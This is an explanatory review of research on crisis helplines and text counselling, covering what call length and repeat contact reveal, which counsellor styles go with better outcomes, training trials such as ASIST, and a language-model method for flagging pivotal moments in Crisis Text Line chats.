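Two other studies of Samaritans show how much call length can change for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the call. Turkington, Mulvenna and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior of Callers to a Crisis Helpline*, compared four weeks just before the first confirmed COVID-19 case in Ireland with four weeks of lockdown. The average call length rose from 10.3 to 11.8 minutes, and the median, the length that half of all calls exceed, rose from 4.2 to 6.5 minutes. People who called in both periods also talked for longer in the second. The volunteers are unlikely to have become better listeners in that time. The researchers point to isolation, worsening mental illness and the loss of other support.

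The other study, *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Potts and colleagues, 2024), examined 4.6 million landline calls to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, which lasted about 16 minutes on average. The phone system sends each call to the next free volunteer, who may be in another part of the country. Calls were consistently shorter when a branch in the caller's own region answered. Callers in Northern Ireland, for instance, talked for an average of 692 seconds to a volunteer in Northern Ireland and 883 seconds to one in Scotland, a difference of more than three minutes.

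The system doesn't match volunteers to callers' problems, so the difference in call length probably has something to do with who answered, but the researchers couldn't tell what from the logs. Callers may feel more anonymous with someone from far away and so tell them more, in which case the extra minutes are probably a good thing. Or the two may struggle with each other's accents or take longer to build rapport, in which case the extra minutes are a drawback.

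### Why writing takes longer

Text and chat conversations last much longer than phone calls, as the 988 averages showed. People type more slowly than they speak, and each person has to wait while the other types. People can also put the phone down while texting and come back later, so the recorded length may include time they spent doing something else.

In the median Danish session, the counsellor sent 11 messages over 69 minutes, and the median wait for a reply was about three minutes. A session with those values would include roughly half an hour of waiting. The mean duration was much higher, at 2 hours 50 minutes, because a few sessions ran into the next day. The longest lasted 47 hours.

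A service's rules also affect how long conversations last. According to Mental Health Innovations' *Abrupt conversation endings*, Shout, the British text line, limits the length of conversations because of demand, and they usually last between 45 and 60 minutes. At a service like that, a 55-minute conversation may have ended naturally, or the volunteer may have had to end it.

### Does a longer session help children?

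Sindahl and van Dolen's *Texting at a Child Helpline* (2020), which uses the same 603 Danish sessions, seems to clearly support longer conversations. Medical Xpress' *What features make text-based counseling effective?* (March 2020) reported that the total length of a text counselling session mattered more than the number of messages. Sindahl's thesis includes an earlier manuscript of the paper with the full analysis.

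In the manuscript, the number of messages matters more than the news report suggests. Of all the session features the researchers tested, it had the strongest association with how children rated the session right afterwards, and more messages went with lower ratings. Its standardised coefficient was −0.26, compared with +0.18 for duration. Each coefficient is the expected change in the rating, in standard deviations, when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

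The effect of duration looks much smaller in minutes and rating points. One standard deviation of duration was 330 minutes, and one standard deviation of the rating was 0.88 points on a five-point scale. An extra five and a half hours was therefore associated with a rating about 0.16 points higher.

Without adjusting for the other features, there was no association at all, because the plain correlation between duration and the rating was zero. The adjusted figure differs because long sessions tended to have two other features that went with lower ratings. Their counsellors were slower to reply (a correlation of 0.64 with duration, and a coefficient of −0.16), and they contained more counsellor messages (0.32 and −0.26). Multiplying each pair gives the amount that each feature takes away:

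0.18 − (0.64 × 0.16) − (0.32 × 0.26) = 0.18 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.00

So the benefit of duration appears only when comparing sessions with equally quick counsellors and equal numbers of messages. Those sessions differ in length mainly because of the child's own pace, which means the finding is mostly about children who took their time. Sindahl suggests that they benefited from being able to reflect before answering, and advises counsellors to reply promptly and not to stretch the session themselves. That seems sensible, although children who were less upset may also have felt more able to wander off between messages.

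The sample also limits what the study can show about staying in a conversation. It included only sessions that the counsellor had ended, which excluded children who stopped replying. The 603 sessions in the sample were a tenth of the 6,060 that qualified. The children who answered were younger than the rest, and younger children gave higher ratings. The manuscript's title said that a session's features "influence" its impact, but the published title says, more accurately, that they "are associated with" it.

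Other research on children's helplines is mixed on whether longer conversations help. Sindahl cites a study of a chat service in which longer sessions were associated with worse results for children seeking emotional support, possibly because the children spent too long on painful feelings. In another study cited in the thesis, peer-support chats with more messages received higher quality ratings.

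### Why length is so hard to interpret

The most obvious difficulty is that people in worse trouble often need more time. At Open Up, the Hong Kong text service, a small group who went on to use it almost every week had first conversations averaging 81 minutes, compared with 55 for people who came only once. Counsellors and the service's software had also rated about 17% of the frequent users at high or crisis risk of suicide, compared with 6% of the one-time users, according to Xu and colleagues.

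This can make a helpful conversation look harmful. The table uses invented numbers for 200 people, half of whom had a short conversation and half a long one.

| | Felt better after a short conversation | Felt better after a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mild distress | 85% of 80 people | 90% of 20 people |
| Severe distress | 50% of 20 people | 60% of 80 people |
| Everyone | 78% of 100 people | 66% of 100 people |

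Longer conversations have better outcomes within both groups but worse outcomes overall, because most of the people who had them were severely distressed. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that counsellors should end conversations sooner. With different numbers, the same problem could make useless extra time look valuable, for instance if isolated people who were glad of any company stayed longest and gave the highest ratings.

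Relief can also end a conversation. Someone who feels calmer after ten minutes may leave, while someone who is still desperate after 40 minutes stays on the line. Short conversations also include many that failed, because people who give up leave early, so the group mixes some of the best conversations with some of the worst. As the Open Up data showed, anyone who leaves near the low point of a session leaves before the usual recovery, which also makes short conversations look worse.

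The length of a conversation also depends on things unrelated to the person's state. A fast typist can cover in 20 minutes what takes someone else an hour. A counsellor with six people waiting may end a conversation that would have continued at a quieter time. In principle, researchers could estimate the effect of length by comparing similar people who happened to arrive at busy and quiet times. But busy hours may attract different callers, and a counsellor under pressure is probably more distracted as well as quicker, so any difference in outcome might not be due to length.

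An AI company that looks at the length of its users' conversations has all of these problems, except that it has no queue. Average length could rise because the assistant has become more pleasant to talk to, because its answers have become wordier, or because more of its users are in trouble.

### The people who keep coming back

Return visits are an uncertain measure of success because people may come back because the service was good, because they still need help, or both. Open Up's data give some support to both explanations. On a five-point scale, people who later returned said they felt better after their first session than one-time users did (4.01, compared with 3.91), but they were also at somewhat higher risk. The difference in ratings is small, and only about one user in six answered the survey.

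Repeat users also vary. Most of Open Up's repeat users made a few contacts close together. Another third, whom Xu and colleagues call intermittent, made about eight contacts in a year on average, often months apart, perhaps when exams or money troubles recurred. The remaining 70 people, the "persistent-intensive" users, contacted the service an average of 154 times in the year after their first session, on 94 different days. They were 0.3% of all users and accounted for 14.5% of all sessions.

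Telephone lines have the same imbalance. Earlier studies cited by Grigorash and colleagues found that about 3% of callers used between 47% and 60% of a service's capacity. Such comparisons are unreliable because researchers don't agree on what a frequent caller is. In a systematic review cited by Xu and colleagues, a third of the studies gave no definition, another third grouped frequent callers with anyone who had called more than once, and the rest set the threshold at more than eight calls a month without explaining why. This may partly explain why some studies find that frequent callers are more suicidal than other callers, while one review found no difference.

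### Dependence or need?

Many services worry that people who call very often come to depend on the line. Samaritans restricts phone numbers used for more than 20 hours of conversation with volunteers, or more than 100 calls, in any 30 days, according to Hunt's article *The Samaritans* in the British newspaper Morning Star. Those limits average 40 minutes or just over three calls a day. The charity's caller support team told one caller that frequent contact may increase dependence, and that people contact the service more as they come to rely on it more.

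Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that Open Up's lack of strict time limits may have encouraged some users to depend on it, and that constant support on demand could undermine people's ability to cope by themselves. They recommend scheduled sessions with the same counsellor, a goal for each session and, if the person is willing, a referral to longer-term help.

Helen Timson, the caller in Hunt's article, sees it differently. She has complex post-traumatic stress disorder and was grieving for her mother when an automated message told her that Samaritans had restricted her number for up to 30 days. She turned down the charity's offer of calls at agreed times because her needs were unpredictable, and said she would never call again. She also could not have known she was near a limit, because Samaritans' website mentioned the policy only in a passage on abusive and threatening behaviour.

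Some of the evidence fits her account better than the charity's. At Open Up, 70% of the persistent-intensive users raised mental disorders or emotional problems in their first session, compared with 52% of one-time users, and they were also more likely to mention medical problems and addiction. Because these were first sessions, dependence on the service can't have caused the problems. In *Texting for help*, Sindahl, Cote and colleagues found that children who texted a Danish helpline about suicide got in touch again more often than those who texted about other things. We would expect people with severe and lasting problems to call more than others even if no one became dependent on a crisis line.

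A person who starts with a serious need can still become dependent on the line, relying on it in a way that crowds out friends or treatment. But an increase in contacts isn't evidence of dependence, because a worsening illness would produce the same increase. Xu and colleagues haven't shown that dependence grew at Open Up either. They analysed people's first sessions and say they didn't study how behaviour changed over time. Only seven of the 70 frequent users answered the survey after their first session, so we know little about what they thought.

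Services also have a simpler reason for limits, since time spent with one caller can keep someone else from getting through. This reason holds whether or not frequent callers are dependent. Services unfortunately mix the two reasons, even though telling callers that a limit is for their own good requires evidence that it helps them, and rationing doesn't. The need to ration applies much less to an AI assistant, which can talk to any number of people at once. Without a queue to justify limits, the company behind it would have to decide whether frequent use was harmful to the person.

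To find out, researchers would have to follow people after their contact changed. If dependence is the main problem, those who move to scheduled calls should gradually do as well or better and find more support elsewhere. If the calls were meeting a need, some should get worse or turn up in emergency departments. Researchers couldn't tell which had happened from a fall in calls alone. Timson's calls stopped altogether, and Samaritans' log would look the same if she had recovered.

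## Which ways of talking go with better endings?

Researchers can tell little from the length of a conversation about whether it helped, so they have also studied what counsellors say. Conversations tend to end better when the counsellor is warm, responds to the details of what the person says and works out the next steps with them. The evidence for active listening is more mixed, which is surprising given how many services teach it. Active listening means reflecting back what people say, naming their feelings and asking open questions, so that they can find their own way forward. But most of this research only finds associations, and counsellors change how they talk depending on how the person is doing.

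### What raters heard on 2,611 calls

For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), Brian Mishara, a suicide researcher in Montreal, and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American helpline network. Trained raters listened to the calls live and unannounced, and scored them on a fixed form. The centres differed greatly in how they helped callers and how well they did it.

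The team compared what helpers did with how callers changed across 1,431 crisis calls. Callers did better when helpers showed more empathy and respect. They also did better when helpers scored higher on two scales derived by factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together. One scale covered a supportive approach and good contact with the caller. The other covered collaborative problem-solving, in which helper and caller work out the problem and the next steps together. A third scale, active listening, had no significant relationship with outcomes. The team advised centres to recruit people who already have the helpful qualities and to train them in the methods supported by evidence.

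Raters judge empathy and respect partly by impression. A rater who has just heard a caller calm down may rate the helper higher on both, so the ratings would be associated with better endings even if neither empathy nor respect had made any difference.

### Scoring a call while it happens

An earlier study, *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997), covered 617 calls to two centres in Quebec. Ethics committees had forbidden recording, so five graduate students listened live and put each thing the volunteer said into one of 20 categories, such as acceptance, advice or reflection, with no chance to replay it. They coded 66,953 responses in all, and when two of them coded the same call, they agreed on 86% of responses.

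The observers also rated how depressed the caller seemed at the start and end of the call. The volunteers rated how likely the caller was to attempt suicide in the next two days. The centres recorded whether the caller and volunteer had agreed that the caller would not attempt suicide and would follow up on the problem.

A clustering program sorted the calls into two styles. In 391 calls, volunteers expressed more acceptance and approval. The researchers called this style Rogerian, after Carl Rogers, the psychologist who developed a non-directive form of therapy. In the other 226 calls, which they called directive, volunteers asked more investigative questions and gave more advice. Callers' mood improved in 16% of the Rogerian calls and 10% of the directive ones, and the caller and volunteer reached an agreement in 72% and 61%, respectively. The volunteers' ratings of suicidal urgency fell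 about equally often in both styles.

Callers hung up before the end in 11% of the non-directive calls and 20% of the directive ones. Questions and advice might drive people away, but early hang-ups might also cause calls to be classed as directive. Volunteers at both centres always asked about suicide risk near the start, so if a caller hung up during those questions, the record would be mostly questions and the program might class the call as directive. Mishara and Daigle found the same two styles after leaving out calls of a minute or less, but that doesn't rule out the problem, since callers can also hang up after the first minute.

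The benefits also depended on the caller. Among long-term repeat callers, a more non-directive style went with better mood, but not with lower urgency or a better chance of reaching an agreement.

### Why the result on active listening is disputed

The 1997 study seems to support listening, while the 2007 study found no benefit from it. One possible reason is that the Quebec volunteers asked about risk and tried to agree on a plan in every call, even the least directive ones. Listening more may help when a call already includes those steps, but add little when helpers listen a great deal and never get to the problem.

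The studies also define listening differently. The table compares the Quebec study with Daniel Cox and colleagues' later study of Canadian crisis chats.

| What the counsellor does | Quebec calls (1997) | Crisis chats (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or reassures | Non-directive | Active listening |
| Reflects back what the person said | Directive | Active listening |
| Asks questions to gather information | Directive | Problem-solving if closed, usually active listening if open |
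| Gives information or advice | Directive | Problem-solving |

Reflection is perhaps the best-known active listening technique, but it was more common in the Quebec calls that the researchers labelled directive. A counsellor who reflected more could therefore look more directive in the Quebec study and more of a listener in the other.

A third possibility is that the quality of listening statements matters more than their number. "That sounds hard" may comfort a caller or just fill a silence, but researchers code it the same way in both cases.

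### From listening to planning

Listening and problem-solving might also help at different points in a conversation. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, tested this with 269 chats from a crisis centre in British Columbia. All the visitors were adults who had said they were suicidal and were using the centre for the first time. Coders labelled every clause the counsellors wrote as one of 21 behaviours and counted each behaviour as either active listening or problem-solving. This gave the percentage of listening and problem-solving in each counsellor turn.

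Coders also judged 202 of the chats resolved and 67 unresolved. They usually judged a chat resolved because the visitor had become clearly less distressed or less suicidal. They judged it unresolved if the visitor was clearly no better, turned down a referral, said that the chat hadn't helped or left over the counsellor's protests. No coder scored both the style and the outcome of the same chat, so a coder's judgement of the outcome couldn't influence their score for the counsellor's style.

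Over whole chats, active listening made up a similar share of what counsellors did in resolved chats (63%) and unresolved ones (67%). But 94% of the variation in style was within chats, and whole-chat averages hide it. The next table shows how the share of active listening changed during chats. Figures marked "about" are estimates made by putting turn numbers into the published curves.

| Point in the chat | Active listening, resolved | Active listening, unresolved |
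|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 84% |
| Turn 30 | about 46% | about 51% |
| Turn 60 | about 28% | 40% |
| End of the longest chats | 9% | 46% |

Counsellors kept moving towards problem-solving in resolved chats, but in unresolved chats this shift slowed and then reversed. Cox and colleagues suggest that counsellors in the unresolved chats may have started on solutions before building enough trust, then noticed the strain and gone back to listening too late.

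The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. It begins at turn 60, but unresolved chats averaged about 30 turns with a standard deviation of 14, so probably only a handful of the 67 lasted that long. The researchers also fitted the unresolved chats with a kind of curve that must rise again after it levels off, even where there are no data. By turn 30, when a typical chat was ending, the gap was only about five percentage points.

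The definitions of outcome and style also partly overlap. A chat counted as unresolved if the visitor turned down a referral, and a visitor who accepted one probably received details of where to go, which count as problem-solving. Still, listening first and planning later is plausible as a general order. Cox and colleagues cite an older study of phone calls, mostly from people who weren't suicidal, in which successful helpers assessed the crisis first, turned to feelings in the middle and worked on solutions in the last third.

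### Trust when someone badly wants to die

If counsellors need trust before they can plan, people who have trouble trusting them are at a disadvantage. Cox, Deptuck and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of the Therapeutic Bond When Working With Clients*, studied how trust develops in 354 text-based sessions with suicidal adults. Raters scored how strongly the person wanted to die, their bond with the counsellor in each quarter of the session, and the outcome.

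People with a stronger desire to die had weaker early bonds with the counsellor. Weaker early bonds then grew less, and less growth went with worse outcomes. The estimated effect along this chain was −0.474, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.782 to −0.203, which excludes zero and makes chance an unlikely explanation. The model also fitted the data better than several alternatives. But an unmeasured factor, such as exhaustion, could separately weaken the bond and worsen the outcome. Progress may also build trust, rather than only result from it.

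Both studies by Cox and colleagues included only sessions of at least 30 minutes. People who trust a helper less are more likely to leave early, so the weakest bonds are probably missing from the data.

The finding gives counsellors a reason not to take a cold reply in the first few minutes as a sign that the person doesn't want help. Earlier research suggests that people who want to die often behave in ways that push others away. The researchers advise counsellors to try to understand the person's suffering rather than focus on rating their risk as low, medium or high. They recommend practising with a loosely structured interview so that counsellors can pay attention to the person instead of trying to remember the next question, but warn against using it as a script.

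### Moving forwards and looking back

Hand-coding is slow and depends on a list of categories chosen in advance. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) introduces a measure that requires no hand-coding or preset categories. It estimates whether a counsellor's sentence is meant to move the conversation forwards or to respond to what the texter has already said.

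The measure is based on how much the messages before and after a phrase usually vary. When counsellors at Crisis Text Line asked whether texters had "confided to anyone", the replies were fairly predictable, with words like "sister" and "friend", but the question could follow almost any kind of message. The phrase "sounds frustrating" nearly always followed a description of something frustrating, but the replies to it could be about anything.

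To turn this into a number, a program first represents each texter message as a point, so that messages about similar things lie close together. For each counsellor phrase, it finds all the texter messages that came right after it and calculates their average distance from a central point. This is the phrase's forwards range. The backwards range is the same calculation for the messages that came right before. The score, called orientation, is the difference:

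orientation = backwards range − forwards range

Suppose the messages before "confided to anyone" have a range of 0.8 and the replies have a range of 0.6 (invented numbers). The orientation is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the phrase is oriented forwards. If the ranges were swapped, as they might be for "sounds frustrating", the orientation would be −0.2.

A sentence's score is a weighted average of its phrases' scores. Each message gets two scores, one for its most backward-looking sentence and one for its most forward-looking, because a counsellor can acknowledge a feeling and ask about next steps in the same message. The scores don't depend on the texter's actual reply, so a program could calculate them during a live conversation.

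Zhang checked the measure by hand-labelling 400 sentences according to the strategies that counsellors learn in training. Reflections and affirmations tended to be backward-looking, questions about coping or plans tended to be forward-looking, and questions exploring the problem fell in between. Messages also tended to become more forward-looking as conversations went on, in line with the training.

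The researchers then applied the measure to 234,433 conversations. Texters had rated 26% of these, and 89% of the ratings were positive. In conversations that texters found helpful, counsellors looked back more on both scores. In the longest conversations, counsellors' most backward-looking sentences responded less to what the texter had said, and their most forward-looking sentences pushed less towards a next step. The service's staff suggested that texters who feel unheard keep returning to the same concerns, which prolongs the conversation.

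The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why helpful conversations involved more looking back, while Cox and colleagues found slightly more problem-solving in resolved chats. A texter can be grateful to someone who understood them and still be suicidal at the end, and Cox's coders would probably call that conversation unresolved.

Counsellors can move a conversation forward while also responding to what the texter has said. In the 30% of conversations that included a risk assessment, counsellors' opening messages were more forward-looking than usual, presumably because they were asking about suicide. But throughout these conversations, their most backward-looking sentences also responded more closely than usual to what the texter had said.

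### Specific replies and scripted ones

In writing, a counsellor can't use tone of voice or a sympathetic silence. Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues (2024), in *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*, studied how counsellors build rapport without them. They chose 314 text and chat conversations from the American child abuse hotline run by Childhelp to cover a wide range of people and outcomes, and compared the 45 that help-seekers had rated most highly on every question with those that had mostly negative ratings.

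Surprisingly, counsellors made more rapport-building statements in the less successful conversations, even though these were about as long as the successful ones. In less successful conversations, counsellors tended to be vague ("I'm sorry to hear that") or to repeat the person's own words. In successful ones, they more often mentioned something specific without just repeating it ("I am sorry to hear Mama is sick"). They also asked narrower questions. One asked "What is it that you would like to vent about?", while some counsellors in less successful conversations asked only "What's happening?"

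In another conversation, a young person described caregivers who screamed at them and made hurtful remarks about their gender identity. The counsellor said it must be hard to be happy living with people like that. The young person hadn't mentioned being unhappy, so the counsellor had understood something they left out, beyond repeating their words. The young person went on to disclose suicidal thoughts.

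Schwab-Reese and colleagues suggest that specific replies build rapport faster, so counsellors need fewer of them. But counsellors may keep trying to build rapport because the conversation is going badly. The groups were too small for formal statistical tests, so the comparison is more useful for suggesting how to word a reply than for measuring how much the wording matters. Its results are consistent with the idea that the 2007 study found no benefit from active listening because technique scores don't measure quality.

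*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026) reports interviews with 39 young adults in Oregon, two-thirds of whom had used a crisis text service. Some described receiving vague replies. Phoebe compared the experience to a customer service chatbot and said she could tell that counsellors were going through a list of things to ask and say. Bernadette's counsellor praised her for reaching out, but she wanted a response to the specifics of what she had shared. Ray had repeatedly received the same breathing exercises and asked a counsellor to skip them because they didn't help him, but the counsellor sent them anyway.

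Several participants also felt that counsellors offered resources too quickly. This seems to conflict with computational studies in which texters were more satisfied when counsellors spent less time on the early stages and more on next steps. The interviewers suggest that quick progress works if the counsellor has built rapport efficiently, but otherwise feels rushed.

Experiences varied a lot, even for the same person. The paper reports that nobody's distress worsened because of a text service, but it quotes one participant, Alex, who said texting had made them feel slightly worse as a teenager. Some people went back to services they had found unhelpful because they wanted whatever help came to mind first. The participants were a convenience sample, so their complaints don't show how common scripted replies are.

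Larger-scale research on text counselling also supports specific replies. Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines* reports that successful counsellors personalised their messages and paraphrased what texters said to check that they had understood.

### What happens right after each reply

Overall ratings can't show which reply made a difference. *Empath*, the study of 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, examines counsellors' responses alongside the texter's messages immediately before and after. A language model labelled the emotion in each texter message, and the researchers converted each label into a distress score between 0 and 1. They then compared how the score changed after different kinds of response.

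| Counsellor's response | Share of responses | Average change in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 3.5% | Largest fall, but uncertain |
| Suggestions | 12.1% | Fall |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 37.4% | Fall |
| Reflection of feelings | 5.0% | Smaller fall |
| Question | 24.3% | Slight rise |
| Restatement or paraphrase | 6.3% | Slight rise |

Questions and restatements draw people out, as the researchers note, so distress may fall later. The results therefore don't show that counsellors should give more information and ask fewer questions.

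Suppose a texter's distress is 0.70. The counsellor asks a question, and distress rises to 0.75 as the texter explains that they blame themselves for the death. The counsellor then reassures them about this, and it falls to 0.50. A three-message comparison scores the question +0.05 and the reassurance −0.25, even though the question made that reassurance possible.

Giving information, by contrast, can look more helpful than it is. Texters tend to say thank you for it, and the method counts gratitude as low distress, much as the Open Up labelling counted it as positive. In one paraphrased conversation, a counsellor told a bereaved parent about an online community for people in similar situations, and the parent thanked them warmly. Counsellors also tend to give information late in a conversation, when many texters are already calmer.

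After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time. Yet 91% of conversations started with a negative message and 71% ended with a positive one. This gradual improvement may depend on several replies together, or on a few pivotal moments that an average over thousands of replies would hide.

These results come only from Black texters who filled in an optional survey afterwards, so people who left early are probably underrepresented. The emotion labels are also less reliable for messages in African American English. The model labelled one message "hopeful" because the texter mentioned an understanding son, but the texter's point was that almost nobody else understood.

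### Counsellors adapt to the person

In all of these studies, counsellors chose what to say in response to how the person was doing. Suppose two people are equally upset when they start their chats. One gets a kind message from her sister partway through and begins to feel calmer, so her counsellor moves on to making a plan. The other is still crying, so his counsellor keeps listening. The chat with more planning ends better, but only because of the sister's message.

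The bias can also run the other way, as it does when the most distressed people have the longest conversations. If counsellors also use active listening most with those people, that could be another reason the 2007 study found no benefit from it.

Counsellors do adapt their referrals to the caller's risk. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 77% of calls from higher-risk callers ended in a referral, compared with 49% of other calls. Referrals might therefore go with worse outcomes later, just as being in treatment did among the Lifeline callers.

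Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil dealt with part of the problem by repeating their analysis by counsellor instead of by conversation, and the results held. A difficult texter can affect both the counsellor's style and the rating in one conversation, but has much less effect on the counsellor's averages over many. But counsellors who habitually look back may also be kinder or more experienced, and either could explain their better ratings. The same caution applies to a Dutch study that used machine learning to link counsellors' messages to how visitors felt after a chat.

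### Can a better style be taught?

A randomised trial of training avoids much of this problem, because callers' moods can't affect which centres receive the training. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) reports such a trial of the ASIST course in the US Lifeline network. The course teaches helpers to explore a suicidal person's feelings about both living and dying.

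LivingWorks (2023), the company that sells the course, describes the trial's design in a summary. The researchers randomly assigned 17 centres to training conditions using a wait-list design, in which centres still waiting for the training serve as the comparison. The people who monitored the calls didn't know which counsellors had taken the course, and the counsellors didn't know that anyone was monitoring them. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) reports a second trial, which tested training in motivational interviewing at the Dutch service 113 Suicide Prevention.

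| | ASIST | Motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Telephone, United States | Chat, Netherlands |
| Comparison | 17 centres, randomly assigned | The same 55 counsellors before and after training |
| Conversations | 1,507 calls | 756 chats |
| Source of the outcomes | Monitored calls | Help-seekers' own ratings |
| Result | Better with training | No difference |

Callers were significantly more likely to be less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of calls with ASIST-trained counsellors. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), an independent summary, reports that trained counsellors kept callers on the phone longer and talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying and support from people the caller knew. They were no better at building rapport or showing empathy, and they didn't assess suicide risk more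 thoroughly.

This trial is the best evidence that counsellors can learn to help people more. But the researchers randomised the course as a whole, so the trial can't show whether talking about reasons for living or the longer calls made the difference. LivingWorks therefore goes too far when it claims that the trial proved the course's unique features effective. The trial also included fairly few centres, so chance differences between them matter more than you'd expect in a trial of 1,507 calls.

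LivingWorks also points out that risk assessment wasn't related to how callers felt at the end. It is still worth doing, because asking about plans and past attempts can show counsellors who needs urgent help, even if it doesn't make callers feel better. Gould, Cross and colleagues were concerned that counsellors in both groups asked these questions too seldom.

The Dutch trial was not randomised. Counsellors first used the service's usual five-phase method, then trained in motivational interviewing and used that instead. The new method is based on the idea that people in crisis have mixed feelings about big decisions, such as whether to seek treatment. The counsellor tries to draw out "change talk", in which people give their own reasons for doing something that would help. A counsellor might ask what would be better if treatment worked, instead of arguing for treatment.

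Visitors rated their urge to kill themselves on a seven-point scale before and after the chat. The rating fell by an average of 1.49 points with the usual method and by 0.03 points less with motivational interviewing (95% confidence interval from 0.23 points more to 0.30 points less). The training may therefore have had a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely unless other differences between the two periods hid it. None of the other eight risk factors differed significantly either.

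Counsellors did pick up the techniques. About 93% of their responses were consistent with motivational interviewing, but change talk from visitors was only 40% or 48% (the paper gives both figures), far below the benchmark of 78%. Janssen and colleagues blame the short training, about seven hours of workshops plus optional coaching that most counsellors seem to have attended only once or twice. They also note that chat is slow and that people in crisis need time to talk about their pain before they can talk about change, so counsellors may have run out of time.

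They also suggest that a single conversation with someone so distressed can't achieve much more than the usual method did. The trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no follow-up to show whether more visitors went on to seek treatment, as people had in earlier trials of motivational interviewing.

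## Can the moments that decide a conversation be found?

Scores for a counsellor's style describe whole conversations, but some replies probably matter far more than others. A counsellor who knew in advance which ones could slow down or ask a supervisor for help. Researchers at Cornell University have developed a way to identify such moments during live conversations at Crisis Text Line. It finds the points where a forecast of whether the person will leave early depends most on what the counsellor says next. Nobody has yet shown that a better reply at those points would keep people talking, or that staying longer would leave them better off.

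### Scoring a moment before the reply

Nguyen and colleagues call a moment in a conversation pivotal if the next reply could greatly change how it is likely to end. They borrow the idea of suspense from economics. A chess position, for example, is suspenseful if the next move could greatly change who is likely to win.

The method has three steps, which it repeats after every message from the texter. First, a language model that the researchers trained on 10,000 of the service's conversations writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send. Next, a forecaster, a separate model that estimates how likely the texter is to leave prematurely, reads the conversation so far with each of the ten replies added in turn. This gives ten estimates. The last step is to calculate their variance, which is the pivotal score:

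pivotal score = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² over the ten replies

Here pᵢ is the forecast chance of departure after reply i, and p̄ is the mean of all ten forecasts. The table shows three invented moments.

| Forecast chance of departure after the ten replies | Mean | Pivotal score |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.20 and five at 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Five at 0.38 and five at 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.0004 |
| All ten at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

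In the first row, every forecast is 0.2 away from the mean, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. In the second row, the distance is only 0.02. The average risk is the same in both, but the reply matters much more in the first. In the third row, the texter will probably leave no matter what the counsellor says, so the score is zero.

The researchers also tried a simpler measure called range, which is how much the ten replies differ in meaning. Its weakness is that it can be high for questions like "What is your name?", whose answers vary widely but rarely affect how a conversation ends.

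The method needs only the messages sent so far, so a service could use it during a conversation to alert a counsellor or supervisor, or afterwards to choose moments for review. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that AI systems in less critical settings could switch to a more capable model at pivotal moments.

### Slower replies and a human judge

The researchers tested the score on 1,000 conversations, half of which had ended in premature departure. They compared the highest-scoring tenth of moments with the lowest-scoring tenth.

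Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at high-scoring moments and 94.5 seconds at low-scoring ones. The 7.5-second difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the replies were about equally long, so extra typing doesn't explain it. Counsellors therefore seem to recognise some of these moments themselves. But the increase is only 8%, and some of it may be time spent reading a longer or more painful message. The simpler range measure showed no significant difference in reply time.

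A human judge also compared the highest- and lowest-scoring moments in each of 20 conversations and chose the more pivotal one. The judge picked the higher-scoring moment in 16 of the 20 conversations. Someone guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. Still, these pairs were the easiest to tell apart, and the judge was one of the paper's authors, because privacy rules limited who could read the messages.

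In another check, the forecast changed more after the counsellor's real reply at high-scoring moments than at low-scoring ones, and it was about as likely to get better as worse. This is weaker evidence, because the same forecaster produced both the score and the later change. If its estimates are unstable at some points, they will vary across the simulated replies and also jump after the real one, even if the texter's chance of leaving hasn't changed.

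Nguyen and colleagues then compared these changes with how the conversations ended. After high-scoring moments, the forecast tended to improve in successful conversations and worsen in those that texters left. The method has no access to the real ending, so they argue that this isn't circular. But any forecaster that beats guesswork would show some of the same pattern, because its estimates have to move in the right direction on average, and the largest movements will come where the estimates are most sensitive. The later forecast also includes the texter's next message, so a warm or curt answer could change it regardless of what the counsellor wrote.

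### Why a serious message can score low

At high-scoring moments, texters often said they were unsure what to do, asked for advice or disclosed something significant, such as past trauma. At low-scoring moments, they tended to give background information or describe problems that most counsellors would respond to in similar ways. Late in successful conversations, low-scoring messages included thanks and plans to see a doctor.

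One low-scoring message, in the researchers' paraphrase, was "I've been planning to do this for at least a week." If the texter meant suicide, this was a very serious message. It could still score low because the score measures how much the forecast depends on the reply, not how much danger the person is in. Nearly all the simulated replies may have included a question about the person's safety and so led to similar forecasts. A service that alerted supervisors only to high-scoring moments could miss someone who urgently needed help, so it would still have to assess risk separately.

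Messages that express despair can score high or low. "I'm not sure what to do anymore" scored high, while "I already tried everything, okay?" scored low. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the first texter was still open to options and the second was exhausted. They also say the first message came earlier in its conversation, but in their list of examples, both messages come from the second half of their conversations.

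The low score may also reflect the simulated replies, because the model that writes them learned from what counsellors usually say. If the usual replies don't help someone who has tried everything, all ten forecasts will be similarly bad and the score will be low, even if an unusual reply would have helped.

### How the researchers labelled departures

The method can only be as good as its forecaster. Nguyen and colleagues trained the forecaster on 5,000 conversations, half of which had ended in premature departure and half successfully. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

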